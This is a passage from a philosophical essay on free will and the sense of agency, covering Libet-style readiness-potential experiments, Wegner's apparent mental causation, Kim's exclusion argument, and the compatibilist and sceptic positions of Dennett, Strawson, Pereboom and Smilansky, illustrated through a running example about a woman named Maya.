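Stanford and colleagues also argue that making one's beliefs consistent can make them less accurate. They cite research in which people who were persuaded to change their moral view of the death penalty also changed their minds about whether it deters crime. In the commentators' own research, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent was at work, although the child's circumstances were the same. These are good examples of people fitting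 their factual beliefs to their moral views. But the people in these studies weren't explaining their own past actions, so the findings count more against Cushman's broader theory of how information moves between parts of the mind than against his account of rationalisation.

Others think rationalisation exists mainly to protect our reputations. If Maya can give a respectable reason for snapping, people will think less badly of her, and she will be more convincing if she believes the reason herself. Cushman accepts that this is probably part of why people rationalise, and considers it compatible with his own account. The reputational view explains well why people give reasons to an experimenter who asks for them. It explains the capuchins' behaviour less well, because they had nobody to persuade, though seven monkeys are too few to settle the matter.

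Stanford and colleagues suggest instead that the main benefit is predictability. People whose beliefs, desires and actions fit together are easier to cooperate with, even if some of their beliefs are wrong. When Maya says on Friday that she kept quiet to avoid embarrassing anyone, she may be telling her friends what to expect of her, and they may be surprised or disappointed if she snaps next week. On Ainslie's account of resolve, her answer could also make her more confident that her restraint will last, and so more willing to make the effort again. It could have both effects even if she actually kept quiet because she had slept well.

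## The objection that the feeling of choosing does no causal work

Maya's discomfort on Tuesday, her guilt that evening and the reason she gave on Friday were all products of her brain. A critic can accept that she behaved better on Friday and still deny that any of them helped cause the improvement. The brain processes that made her feel guilty may also have changed her behaviour, with the guilt as a by-product.

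The biologist T. H. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, compared the soul to the bell of a clock, and consciousness to the sound the bell makes, which has no effect on the works that produce it. Huxley made the comparison about animals, then argued that it also holds for people. On his view, the feeling of willing an act is only a sign of the brain state that causes the act. Philosophers call such a feeling epiphenomenal, meaning that it has causes but no effects. William James (1879), in *Are We Automata?*, described the theory as one in which feeling affects the nervous system no more than a shadow affects a traveller's steps.

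Huxley's evidence included the fact that a frog can walk, hop and swim just as well without the part of the brain he thought consciousness depends on. But this doesn't show that consciousness does nothing in a frog that has it. A man who can climb the stairs without the handrail may still use it when it is there. Huxley also described a brain-injured patient who was honest in his normal state but stole whatever he could in an abnormal one. If the patient was unconscious while stealing, as Huxley suspected, then his behaviour changed a great deal when consciousness was missing. The injury could also explain the thefts, so the case settles little, but it is poor evidence that consciousness makes no difference.

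The objection combines three claims:

1. The feeling of choosing does not cause the action it accompanies.
2. The self-model of agency, which is the brain's representation of the person as the cause of her actions and their outcomes, causes nothing at all.
3. Whatever the brain state behind that self-model does, the experience itself adds nothing.

People often cite evidence for the first claim as if it established all three.

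### When the brain signal starts and when people feel the urge

The most famous evidence that the feeling of choosing comes too late to cause the action is an experiment by Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*. The results come from five students, who watched a spot of light circle a screen every 2.56 seconds. They let it go round once, then flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the researchers told them to let the urge appear by itself, without planning. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move.

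Meanwhile, Libet and colleagues recorded the readiness potential, the slow electrical build-up that Rigoni and colleagues also measured. It is too faint to see clearly before a single movement, so Libet's team averaged the recordings from each series of 40 movements. The table gives average times in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

| Series of 40 movements | Number of series | Readiness potential begins | Urge reported |
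|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned ahead | 12 | 1,025 | 233 |
| All movements spontaneous | 20 | 535 | 192 |
| All movements spontaneous, with a late signal | 5 | 270 | 183 |

In most of the spontaneous series, the signal began about a third of a second before the urge, so the urge could not have started the signal. Libet and colleagues took the signal to be the brain initiating the movement, and concluded that the brain can initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act.

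The students' reports were not exact. In separate series, they reported when they felt themselves move, and on average they put this 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They also placed a faint pulse to the skin 47 milliseconds too early. If they misjudged the urge by as much as the pulse, it came only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap between the start of the brain activity and the urge.

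The clock may also have shown only when people noticed that they were already thinking about moving. Frith and Haggard (2018), in *Volition and the Brain*, describe an experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who played tones at random times and asked participants not to move if they were already thinking about moving when they heard one. The results suggested that people start thinking about a movement roughly 1.4 seconds before making it, long before Libet's students reported an urge.

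Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) pooled the available studies in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*. The results were largely consistent with Libet's, but there were remarkably few studies, and the time between the brain signal and the urge remained highly uncertain.

Even taken at face value, the timings do not rule out the urge as a cause of the movement. The urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, early enough to be a link between the brain signal and the muscle. It could therefore help cause the movement without having started the process.

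Libet himself gave consciousness a late role in *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), arguing that a person who becomes aware of an urge can still veto it. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, object that decisions to veto a movement also follow a readiness potential, so they face the same problem as decisions to move. They also cite a later experiment, which found that people lose the ability to stop a movement about 200 milliseconds before it starts, roughly when Libet thought they gained it.

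### Whether the signal is a decision

Schurger and colleagues also dispute the assumption that the readiness potential reflects the brain initiating a movement. They suggest that activity in the brain's movement areas drifts up and down at random. Someone who has agreed to move at some point, but has no reason to choose one moment over another, moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold.

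An example shows how this could produce Libet's signal. Suppose the threshold is 10 units above the resting level, and fluctuations shrink by a fifth on average every tenth of a second. Random fluctuations like these look much the same forwards and backwards in time. So if activity has just reached 10, it was on average about 8 a tenth of a second earlier, 3.3 half a second earlier and 1.1 a full second earlier. If we average the activity leading up to many movements, we get a smooth rise lasting about a second. The rise appears because we selected only the fluctuations that ended in a movement, even though nothing special happened in the brain a second before any of them.

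In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues compare this mistake to one we might make about diets. If we averaged people's weight over the period before they started dieting, we would find it had been rising. But they did not decide to diet when the rise began, and many people gain weight without ever dieting.

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues recorded brain activity before movements and during similar waits that did not end in movement. Fifteen people looked at photographs of nature. On some trials they pressed a button when they wanted the next picture, and on others the picture changed by itself after a similar time. A computer program could distinguish the two kinds of trial very well from brain activity at the moment of the press, but it performed near chance on activity from a tenth of a second earlier. When the researchers instead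 compared activity just before a press with earlier activity from the same trial, as previous studies had done, the program seemed to predict movements much sooner, even with simulated data that contained no signal.

The journal's reviewers pointed out that an experiment with 15 people could have missed a weak early signal. They also noted that the trials differed in whether people moved, so the study provides little direct evidence about when people form an intention.

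In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) told 24 students to press a key whenever they felt like it after about three seconds, but to hold back if they heard a tone. After each tone, the students said whether they had already been preparing to move. The early readiness potential was no stronger when they said yes than when they said no, and it appeared before the tone only on trials where they failed to stop themselves. Gavenas and colleagues conclude that the early readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention. They also acknowledge that a model in which activity rises steadily, at a speed that varies from one movement to the next, can explain many of the same findings as random drift.

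If the decision comes only when brain activity crosses the threshold, it may come at about the time people report the urge, so Libet's timings don't show that the urge comes after the decision. But the urge still might not cause the movement, because crossing the threshold could cause both.

### Feelings of choice that go wrong

Wegner's argument does not depend on Libet's timings. Under his theory of apparent mental causation, people infer from their thoughts whether they willed an action. He and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999 by having a participant and an accomplice move a computer pointer together over pictures of small objects. The participant heard words through headphones, and on some rounds the accomplice secretly steered the pointer to a particular picture and stopped it there. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop if they had heard the object's name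 a few seconds beforehand than if they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards. The feeling of intending can therefore arise when someone else has determined the outcome.

Hypnosis can produce the reverse, an action without the feeling of choosing it. A hypnotist tells someone that her arm is growing too heavy to hold up, and the arm sinks. She knew in advance that it would sink, yet she may report that it fell by itself.

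Wegner concludes that the feeling of willing is never a direct perception of what causes an act. In his account, one system in the brain produces actions and another estimates who produced them. He argues that if the feeling sometimes caused acts and sometimes only seemed to, the mind would need two systems for acting and a third to choose between them. Metzinger has called this inference a non sequitur. Metzinger has a point if we take Wegner to have shown that the feeling never contributes to an act. People sometimes see a mirage of water on a hot road, but they still use their eyes to find real water. Wegner's examples do show that people can act without the feeling and have the feeling without acting, which is a good reason not to treat it as proof of what caused an act.

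The psychologists Adam Bear and Paul Bloom (2016) tested whether people misjudge when they make a choice. In one experiment, which Bear describes in Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will*, five white circles appeared on a screen and participants tried to choose one in their heads before one turned red. They then said whether they had chosen the red circle, chosen another or run out of time. The computer picked the red circle at random, so participants should have been right 20% of the time when they completed a choice. When the circle turned red very quickly, they claimed to have been right more than 30% of the time.

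Bear and Bloom's explanation is that participants unconsciously registered the red circle before they finished choosing, but experienced the choice as coming first. We can estimate how often this would have to happen. If a share *c* of the choices followed the red circle and the rest were guesses, the success rate would be *c* + 0.2 × (1 − *c*), which equals 30% when *c* is 0.125, or one choice in eight.

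The Association for Psychological Science's *Choice May Sometimes Be A Cognitive Illusion* reports that the success rate returned to about 20% when participants had close to a full second, which suggests that they weren't just boasting. But participants could also say that they had run out of time, and they may have used this to excuse wrong guesses. Out of 100 hurried guesses, about 20 would be right and 80 wrong. If participants excused 35 of the wrong ones as too late and none of the right ones, they would report 20 successes in 65 choices, or 31%. This bias would also fade as they got more time and needed the excuse less. Bear reports that in a related experiment the effect persisted even when people were highly confident of their choice, so confusion about the choice is an unlikely explanation.

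Bear himself says the illusion may affect only a few quick choices made without much thought. At most, the experiment shows that people can be wrong by a fraction of a second about when they made up their minds. Maya, by contrast, thought about the quarrel for three days before she saw her friend again.

### Thoughts that come well before the act

Wegner divides what people call conscious will into "phenomenal will", the experience of willing an act, and "empirical will", the actual causal relation between a person's conscious thoughts and her actions. His theory is about the experience. When critics accused him of denying that thoughts cause actions, he answered that thoughts probably do cause them, and that only experiments can settle how. So even if Maya's feeling of choosing to keep quiet on Friday did nothing at that moment, the thoughts she had on Wednesday may have helped to keep her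 quiet.

Conscious thoughts came before the movements in Libet's experiment too. The students had agreed to follow the instructions. According to *The performance of mind* (2026), they had already consciously decided to make the movement, and only their awareness of its exact timing came late. Brass, Furstenberg and Mele (2019), in *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will*, similarly argue that participants form conditional intentions at the start of such an experiment, and that these shape the later decision. A student might think, "When I feel the urge, I'll flex my right wrist." If the researchers had asked for the left wrist, he would presumably have flexed that one.

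The choice of when to flex a wrist is also unusual because there is no reason to prefer one moment to another. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2015), in *Why We Have Free Will*, contrasts it with a night he spent awake comparing ways to begin an essay. He makes a similar criticism of a brain-scanning study in which activity predicted, four seconds before people were aware of choosing, whether they would add or subtract two numbers. The predictions were only about 10% better than chance, so the activity may have been a slight bias towards one option. Brain activity also cannot usually settle what we do four seconds in advance, since drivers react to a sudden hazard much faster than that.

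These replies fit some of Maya's behaviour better than the rest. Frith and Haggard observe that people usually plan the actions they regret or feel responsible for. But Maya did not plan Tuesday's remark, so in this respect it is more like a spontaneous flick of the wrist than Nahmias's essay. Her restraint on Friday is a better example of conscious planning, if she had decided on it beforehand.

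The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies implementation intentions, which are resolutions about what to do in a particular situation. Maya might decide, "If he's late and a cutting remark comes to mind, I'll ask about his day." Nahmias describes a study by Gollwitzer and colleagues in which some dieters resolved to ignore thoughts of tempting food whenever those thoughts came to mind. These dieters later ate less of that food than dieters who had only set a goal of losing weight.

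This evidence concerns what people do long after a conscious thought, which measurements of brain signals before a wrist movement cannot show. But it does not show that the feeling of choosing matters. A plan like this may work because the situation later triggers the response automatically, so that a dieter ignores the thought of cake without feeling that she has chosen to. The study supports Wegner's empirical will but does not challenge his account of phenomenal will.

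### Too late for one act, in time for the next

According to the argument about learning, a hidden process in Maya's brain produces Tuesday's remark, and the process and the remark together produce her self-model, in which she is the one who hurt her friend. The self-model changes what she learns from his hurt look, which changes what she does on Friday. If this is right, the feeling does not cause the action it accompanies, but the self-model does affect her later behaviour.

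Wegner accepts this possibility. In reply to his critics, he wrote that someone who feels she has willed an action that hurt a friend may later apologise or change her behaviour. Huxley's bell can have later effects too. If a clock strikes at the wrong time, its owner may hear it and adjust the works so that it strikes correctly the next day. Similarly, the brain processes that control learning might respond to the self-model.

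But the hidden process may produce both the self-model and the improvement on Friday, without either causing the other. Suppose that 80% of people who feel responsible for hurting a friend keep their temper next time, compared with 40% of those who don't feel responsible. Feeling responsible may have helped them, or people whose brains are good at learning from quarrels may also be prone to feeling responsible, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

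To test this, we can change only the self-model and see whether the next choice changes. If we could make a randomly chosen half of these people feel responsible and the other half not, a later difference in their behaviour would mean the self-model had an effect. If the two halves behaved alike, the self-model would look like a by-product. The philosopher James Woodward built interventionism, a general theory of causation, on this idea. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second by any other route, would change the second.

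The table applies this test to experiments from earlier sections.

| Experiments | What the researchers changed | What else might explain the result | Did later choices or preferences change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and imposed choices (Cockburn; Chambon) | Who made the choice | Real control, attention, enjoyment of choosing | Yes |
| Imaginary gold mines (Dorfman) | Beliefs about what caused the results | Little that is obvious | Yes |
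| Choice blindness (Johansson; Strandberg) | Beliefs about what one had chosen or said | Longer exposure, a wish to seem consistent | Yes |
| Texts against free will | General belief in free will | Changed beliefs about souls, machines or fate | Not reliably |

The gold-mine experiments pass most clearly, since everyone in them chose freely. They changed a belief that was partly about the participants themselves, because the more a result was due to a thief, the less it was due to the participant's choice of mine. The choice blindness experiments changed a belief more directly about the self, but it is harder to rule out the other explanations in the table for their results. Experiments in which people chose blind avoid some of these problems but found smaller effects.

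So the claim that the self-model causes nothing is probably false. But these experiments changed beliefs about causes and choices, and none changed only the bodily feeling that Wegner calls an authorship emotion.

A self-model can also affect one kind of behaviour and not another. Logan and Crump's typists slowed down only after their own errors, although they could not tell which errors were theirs, so their conscious beliefs cannot have controlled the slowing. Maya's sense that the remark was hers could likewise have no effect on how quickly she falls silent when she sees her friend's face, but still affect what she resolves to do on Friday.

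### What the experience itself could add

Huxley could also reply that when researchers change what someone believes about her own choice, they also change her brain, and that the brain state may affect her later behaviour without any contribution from the experience that goes with it. The evidence on learning shows that a representation of oneself as a cause can affect later choices, but it leaves open whether that representation has to be conscious, or to feel like anything, to do so.

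The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument, known as the exclusion argument, that makes Huxley's position hard to dismiss. Applied to Maya, it has four premises:

1. If a physical event, such as Maya's mouth staying shut on Friday, has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Her experience of guilt depends on her brain state but is not identical to it.
3. If an event already has a sufficient cause, nothing else causes it too, unless it has two independent causes, like a man whom two bullets hit at the same moment.
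4. Maya's silence is not like that, since her guilt and her brain state are not independent.

It follows that her experience of guilt did not cause her silence. Kim used the argument against philosophers who say that mental states depend on physical states without being reducible to them, not to show that minds do nothing. On his view, a belief or an intention can be a cause because we can define it by what it does. Maya's judgement that she hurt her friend is whichever brain state plays that part in her thinking. He was less hopeful that the way guilt or pain feels could be a cause, because he thought we could not define it in this way.

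Interventionists reject the third premise. Christian List and Peter Menzies argue that a cause is what makes the difference to whether an effect happens, and that this is sometimes the mental state rather than the exact brain state. Suppose that on Tuesday evening Maya's brain could have been in any of four patterns. In patterns A and B, she judges that her remark hurt her friend, and she keeps quiet on Friday. In patterns C and D, she blames his day at work, and she snaps again. Her brain is actually in pattern A, but B would also have led her to keep quiet, so it made no difference which of the two it was in. Her judgement that the remark was hurtful did make a difference, so on this account it caused her silence, rather than the exact pattern.

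A defender of Kim can reply that making a difference to an effect is not the same as producing it, and that on Friday the neurons alone produced the effect. Another objection is that an ideal test would change the judgement while keeping everything else the same, and nobody can change Maya's judgement while keeping her brain in pattern A. Woodward answers that this demand makes no sense when one state consists of the other, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a football team would still have won if it had played differently but every player had done exactly the same.

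Ordinary people may not see the brain and the mind as competitors either. Nahmias and his colleagues told students about Jill, a woman in the distant future whose brain scanner lets scientists predict everything she thinks and does. They also told the students that all mental activity just is brain activity, yet 87% answered that Jill had free will. Nahmias suggests that the students took the scanner to be recording her reasoning. Their answers suggest that many people can accept that the brain does everything without concluding that conscious thought has no effect, but this doesn't refute Kim.

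The interventionist reply works better for Maya's judgement than for her feeling of guilt. It applies to the feeling only if nobody could have the same brain state without that feeling. Some philosophers think an exact physical copy of Maya could lack all experience. By Kim's first premise, the copy would still keep quiet on Friday, so the feeling would have made no difference. No experiment on learning can rule this out, because researchers cannot remove an experience and leave the brain unchanged.

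Researchers can test whether people learn differently from events they are conscious of and events they register unconsciously. The study of typists shows that some adjustment does not require awareness. Frith and Metzinger propose that conscious regret helps when a person's wishes conflict with what her group expects. Testing this would require a similar comparison, between people who are aware of having broken a norm and people who have registered it only unconsciously. Even if the first group clearly did better, Kim's argument would still hold, because the two groups' brains would also differ.

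Nahmias argues that natural selection should have worked against brain processes that use a lot of energy to enable conscious thought but have no effect on behaviour, since the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy. This is a reason to think that the processes are useful, but Huxley could accept that, because they might be useful even if the experience they produce is not.

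James rejected the automaton theory, and one of his arguments bears more directly on experience. Burns hurt and food is pleasant, which is what we would expect if pain drove animals away from harm and pleasure drew them towards what they need. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have favoured this arrangement, and burns might just as easily have felt pleasant. Likewise, Maya might have felt satisfied when she saw her friend's hurt look, and still have kept quiet on Friday. Huxley would have to say that the laws linking brains to feelings just happen to pair harmful things with unpleasant feelings. The pairing is easier to explain if the feeling is part of what the brain state is, but then Kim's second premise is false.

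## Whether being shaped by one's own self-model amounts to freedom

Suppose Huxley was wrong about the self-model, and Maya kept her temper on Friday partly because she had seen herself on Tuesday as the one who hurt her friend. That may not be enough to make her free, since a thermostat corrects itself too. Compatibilists and sceptics disagree about what freedom requires, so a better learning experiment would not settle whether she is free.

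### The argument from self-governance

The compatibilist's case has three premises:

1. A person is free to the extent that her conduct responds to reasons and to her own record of past conduct.
2. A self-model of agency helps her conduct respond in this way.
3. Determinism does not prevent any of this.
4. So people can be free even if determinism is true, and a self-model of agency can make them freer.

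The gold-mine experiments give premise 2 some support, because people learned differently when they changed their minds about what their own choices had caused. Premise 3 is also plausible, since Maya could learn from Tuesday's quarrel even if a deterministic process led to it. Most of the dispute is about premise 1.

Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of something like the view that being shaped by one's own self-model amounts to freedom. In the foreword to *Just Deserts* (2021), Dennett's debate with the free will sceptic Gregg Caruso, the philosopher Derk Pereboom summarises Dennett's position as the claim that the free will worth wanting is a capacity to respond rationally to one's natural and social surroundings. On this view, the capacity evolved in our species and matures as each person grows up. A thermostat has almost none of it, because it responds only to temperature and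 never revises how it responds.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael explains how such a capacity could arise in a physical world. *Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024), a thesis that builds on Ismael's work, describes her distinction between self-organising and self-governing systems. A flock of birds is self-organising because its shape emerges from the birds' reactions to one another, without anything directing the whole. A self-governing system also brings information about itself together into a single point of view and uses it to direct its parts. A frog snaps its tongue at prey in a fixed way, whereas Maya can deliberate after she notices that her friend is late and before she speaks. A review of Ismael's book *How Physics Makes Us Free* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that she doesn't try to explain why any of this involves conscious experience, but the argument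 above doesn't depend on such an explanation.

Ismael also denies that the laws of physics push Maya towards one choice. The basic laws work in both directions in time, so the state of the world on Friday fixes the past just as the past fixes Friday. This is a good reply to anyone who pictures the past forcing her to stay silent. But an incompatibilist needs only the claim that Maya can't change the past or the laws, and that together they allow just one course of events on Friday. Ismael answers that laws are patterns in what happens, including what people do, so they are not in place before anyone acts. They depend on people's actions in the way that *Hamlet* is a tragedy because of what its characters do. This answer depends on a view of laws that many philosophers reject.

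The psychologist Thomas Hills puts more weight on effort. *Neurocognitive free will* (Hills, 2019) describes free will as a process in which people construct themselves by imagining possible futures and choosing among them. They draw these futures from memory, one at a time, and conscious effort controls how widely they search. One piece of evidence is that people trying to produce a random series of numbers become more predictable when they do another demanding task at the same time. Another is that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, have trouble imagining the future and report a weaker sense of self. Hills thinks free will comes in degrees, and that the account works whether the brain's unpredictability is deterministic or comes from quantum events.

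Hills goes too far, however, in claiming that healthy people always make the choice most consistent with their identity, because they construct that identity as they deliberate. If so, a cruel remark that Maya had thought over would fit her identity just as well as keeping quiet, and it would be hard to see what she was correcting when she regretted it.

### Learning to be responsible from other people

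Other people helped Maya develop her self-control. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, argues that responding to moral reasons is a skill, like speaking a language. Unlike the fragility of a glass, which remains even if nobody touches it, a skill fades without practice, and a social skill also needs other people's reactions. When Maya's friend resents her remark, he is demanding that she explain herself or do better. If she feels guilty and he forgives her, she gains confidence that she can take his feelings into account. She may instead protest that he is always late, and they can argue about which of them should change. In both cases, treating someone as able to respond to reasons helps her develop that ability.

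On McGeer's view, a responsible agent therefore needs only to be open to this kind of influence. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* objects that such a person may do the right things for the wrong reasons. Maya might keep quiet only because she dreads an argument. McGeer could reply that many people start by avoiding trouble and come to care about the reasons themselves. That seems true of children, but it suggests that Maya becomes free when she cares about her friend's feelings, and that her sensitivity to blame is only how she came to care.

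### Which beliefs can become true by being useful

A sceptic may object that all this shows only that it is useful for Maya to think of herself as free, since a belief can be useful even if it is false.

The compatibilist can agree, because the argument identifies freedom with a capacity that a self-model helps to build. It does not treat the benefits of believing we are free as evidence that we are. Whether the usefulness of Maya's belief bears on its truth depends on what she believes. If she believes "I can keep my temper when he's late", the belief may help to make itself true, as the drinker's confidence did in the example based on Ainslie's theory. But no amount of usefulness will make it true that she alone made herself the kind of person she is.

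The compatibilist should also admit that a bias can be useful without making someone free. In the simulations by Chambon and colleagues, learners who gave too much weight to good news about their own choices outperformed unbiased ones. By premise 1, someone who succeeds because of a lucky, flattering mistake is not responding to her record, at least in that respect.

### What the experience of freedom represents

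Some philosophers think the feeling of choosing contains a mistake of its own. In an example from Deery's *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?* (2014), a waiter offers a diner chocolate or vanilla ice cream, and she feels free to choose either. If her experience represents both choices as possible given exactly the same past, it is false under determinism. Maya's experience on Friday would be false in the same way, even though she benefits from weighing up what to say.

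It is unclear whether people's experience represents this. In experiments by Deery, Bedke and Nichols, over 91% of participants who faced a choice reported feeling free to choose either way. After the researchers explained determinism, participants judged this experience to be inconsistent with it. But *The sense of agency does not evidence regulative control* (Marques, 2021) describes an earlier study by Nahmias and colleagues that suggested the opposite. Participants in that study tended to describe the experience as one of being able to choose differently if they had had different reasons.

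The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks that people who find their experience incompatible with determinism misinterpret that experience. Maya's experience on Friday does not present her choice as determined, but that doesn't mean it presents the choice as *un*determined, just as leaving the hills off a map doesn't mark the land as flat. Horgan suspects that people confuse the two. He also argues that the feeling of "I can" evolved to help animals distinguish what they can affect from what they can't, and that it doesn't need to represent anything about determinism to do this.

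The philosopher Shaun Nichols objects that people don't experience headaches as determined either, yet nobody concludes that a headache has no sufficient cause. Horgan therefore needs to explain why people make this mistake about choices but not about headaches.

Marques describes a later proposal by Deery that could fill this gap. When people plan, they imagine making each choice and work out what would follow, treating the choice as a starting point and ignoring whatever might cause it. On Friday, Maya compares what would happen if she spoke and if she kept quiet, without considering what might cause her to do either. Having a headache doesn't require this kind of planning. *Free Will, Inside and Out*, a Pioneer Works article, gives Ismael's related explanation that our decisions seem open to us because we don't know what we will decide until we decide. Both explanations would hold in a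 deterministic world.

In the 2014 paper, Deery also offers a defence that works even if the experience of freedom represents an undetermined choice. Deery compares this experience to that of colour. A red apple seems to have a simple redness spread over its skin, though according to physics nothing has colour in quite that way. We still distinguish seeing a red apple from hallucinating one, because when we see one, the apple has the properties that normally cause such experiences. Deery suggests that the experience of freedom likewise has two contents. One represents a freedom that determinism rules out, and the other is accurate whenever the conditions that normally underlie the experience are present.

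Suppose you wake at night and feel free to switch on the light or leave it off. If you can move normally, your experience is accurate in the second way. If a drug has paralysed you without your noticing, it is inaccurate in both ways. A theory on which every experience of freedom is an illusion cannot account for this important difference. But Deery concedes that the experience may be partly wrong, and he leaves open whether the accurate part is enough for people to deserve blame.

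### A character that nobody chose

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody could deserve blame in the fullest sense, whether or not determinism is true. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. What a person does for a reason depends on how she is mentally, including what she values.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in some respects.
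3. For that, she must have chosen to be that way.
4. But she could choose only in the light of values she already had, and she would have to be responsible for those too.
5. This leads back without end, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

This applies to learning. In the earlier example, Maya's learning rate was 0.4, and one hurt look made keeping quiet her better option. Suppose her brother starts with the same values and is just as sure that his remarks hurt people, but has a learning rate of 0.1. The value he gives to snapping falls from 0.50 to 0.46 after one hurt look, to 0.41 after two, and below 0.40 only after a third. Neither of them chose their learning rate. If Maya raised hers by training herself to notice other people's feelings, she did so because she already cared enough to try.

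Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but argues that how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on what they were already like. Chance doesn't make them responsible for the change either, because nobody is responsible for a random event in her brain. This is a problem for Hills's suggestion that quantum randomness under conscious control could give libertarians the freedom they want, because how a person controls the randomness would still depend on what she was already like.

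Most compatibilists reject step 2. If we had ultimate responsibility in Strawson's sense, it would make sense to suppose that eternal punishment in hell could be just, and a compatibilist can reply that ordinary freedom never required so much. By comparison, people can say something new in a native language they didn't invent. Hartman's *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* adds that common sense seems both to support and to contradict the idea that responsible people must have created themselves. If so, Strawson can't treat the idea as obvious.

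I think the regress refutes the view that people make their own characters from nothing. It doesn't refute premise 1 of the compatibilist argument, because a person can respond to reasons with a character she did not choose. But it does make it harder to see why Maya's brother deserves to suffer more than Maya does for being a slower learner.

### A murderer with somebody else's reasons

In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, Pereboom (2017) challenges compatibilism with a case in which a man meets every compatibilist condition but seems not to deserve blame. The man, Plum, murders White for selfish reasons. Just before Plum starts to think about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, which inevitably leads him to decide to kill White. He would not have killed White otherwise. Still, he wants to be moved by the desire he acts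 on, the desire is not irresistible, and he would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways. He is often selfish anyway, although he sometimes restrains himself for moral reasons.

The argument is then:

1. Plum does not deserve blame.
2. Plum does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person whose actions all trace back to causes beyond her control.
3. So if determinism is true, ordinary people do not deserve blame either.

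To support the second premise, Pereboom describes further cases, each more ordinary than the last, and challenges compatibilists to say where responsibility begins.

A hard-line reply accepts that Plum is responsible, while a soft-line reply finds a relevant difference between him and ordinary people. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) takes the soft line, as does Turyn's *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2026). Turyn argues that the neuroscientists mask Plum's rational abilities, preventing them from working as they otherwise would, much as packing can stop a glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

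The compatibilist argument from self-governance suggests its own soft-line reply. Plum's conduct does not respond to his record in one respect, because the button overrides whatever he has learned from harming people in the past, and nothing he learns from this murder will protect him if the scientists press it again.

Suppose instead that a scientist designed Maya's temperament before she was born, including how much she would care about her friends and how fast she would learn from hurting them. The scientist foresaw both Tuesday's outburst and Friday's restraint, and never interfered again. Maya now has the same feedback loop as anyone else. It would be odd for a compatibilist to say that the scientist's plan makes her unfree if the same temperament, produced by genes and upbringing, would have left her free.

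The hard line seems better here. Maya governs herself as well as other people do, no matter who designed her. The hard line is much less comfortable if the scientist designed her to commit a murder and we have to decide whether she deserves to suffer for it. The example seems to threaten desert more than self-governance. Pereboom would largely agree, since he accepts that people whose actions are causally determined can shape and control what they do in robust ways.

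### Blame without desert

Pereboom denies that people have the control they would need for basic desert. Someone deserves blame in the basic sense if she deserves it just because she knowingly did wrong, whatever good or harm the blame does. Pereboom's foreword to *Just Deserts* illustrates this with a man who has murdered everyone else on a remote island. He can't reform or leave, and nobody will ever visit. Anyone who thinks he should still suffer for what he did probably believes in basic desert.

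Dennett does not defend basic desert either. On his account, a wrongdoer deserves punishment as a footballer who commits a foul deserves a penalty. The referee looks only at what the player did, but the rule exists because the game works better with it. Pereboom replies that punishment justified this way is really an incentive, and that calling it deserved is misleading. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes Dennett and Caruso as "disagreeing to agree", since Caruso accepts almost all of Dennett's practical distinctions, including degrees of autonomy, but denies that they amount to basic desert.

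The sceptic can also keep a form of blame, which Pereboom understands as protest against what someone did. The protest can protect the person she wronged, help repair the relationship and help her become better. Maya's friend can tell her that her remark was unkind, and Maya can accept this and resolve to do better, without either of them thinking that she ought to suffer. She can also learn from the protest, because the learning rule includes her judgement of whether she caused the hurt look but has no term for whether she deserves to feel bad about it. Pereboom would treat dangerous criminals like carriers of a dangerous disease, whom we may confine to protect others but should also try to cure.

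This form of blame leaves out resentment, which McGeer thinks helps people develop the capacity. Perhaps a calm protest would teach Maya just as much, but she might not take her friend seriously unless he was angry. Psychologists could test this by comparing how people behave after calm and angry criticism.

### Smilansky's case for leaving the belief alone

The philosopher Saul Smilansky agrees with sceptics that nobody has the kind of free will that would make them ultimately responsible. He also thinks compatibilists are right that it matters whether someone acts under control or from compulsion, for instance whether a thief could have responded to reasons not to steal. But he thinks this is not enough to sustain everything people value about responsibility. In outline, his case is:

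1. Nobody has ultimate free will.
2. Most people believe, at least vaguely, that they have it.
3. This false belief supports valuable things, such as remorse, pride in one's achievements and the conviction that we must never punish the innocent.
4. So it is generally better to leave the belief alone.

Most people already have the illusion, so Smilansky does not suggest that anyone needs to spread it. He worries, among other things, that people who expect to excuse themselves later will take their obligations less seriously now, as Maya might if she expected to forgive herself quickly.

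Premise 3 is partly a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence for it is weak, since reading arguments against free will has not reliably made people behave worse in experiments. But few participants can have completely given up their belief in free will after reading a short text, so the experiments don't rule out the harm Smilansky fears.

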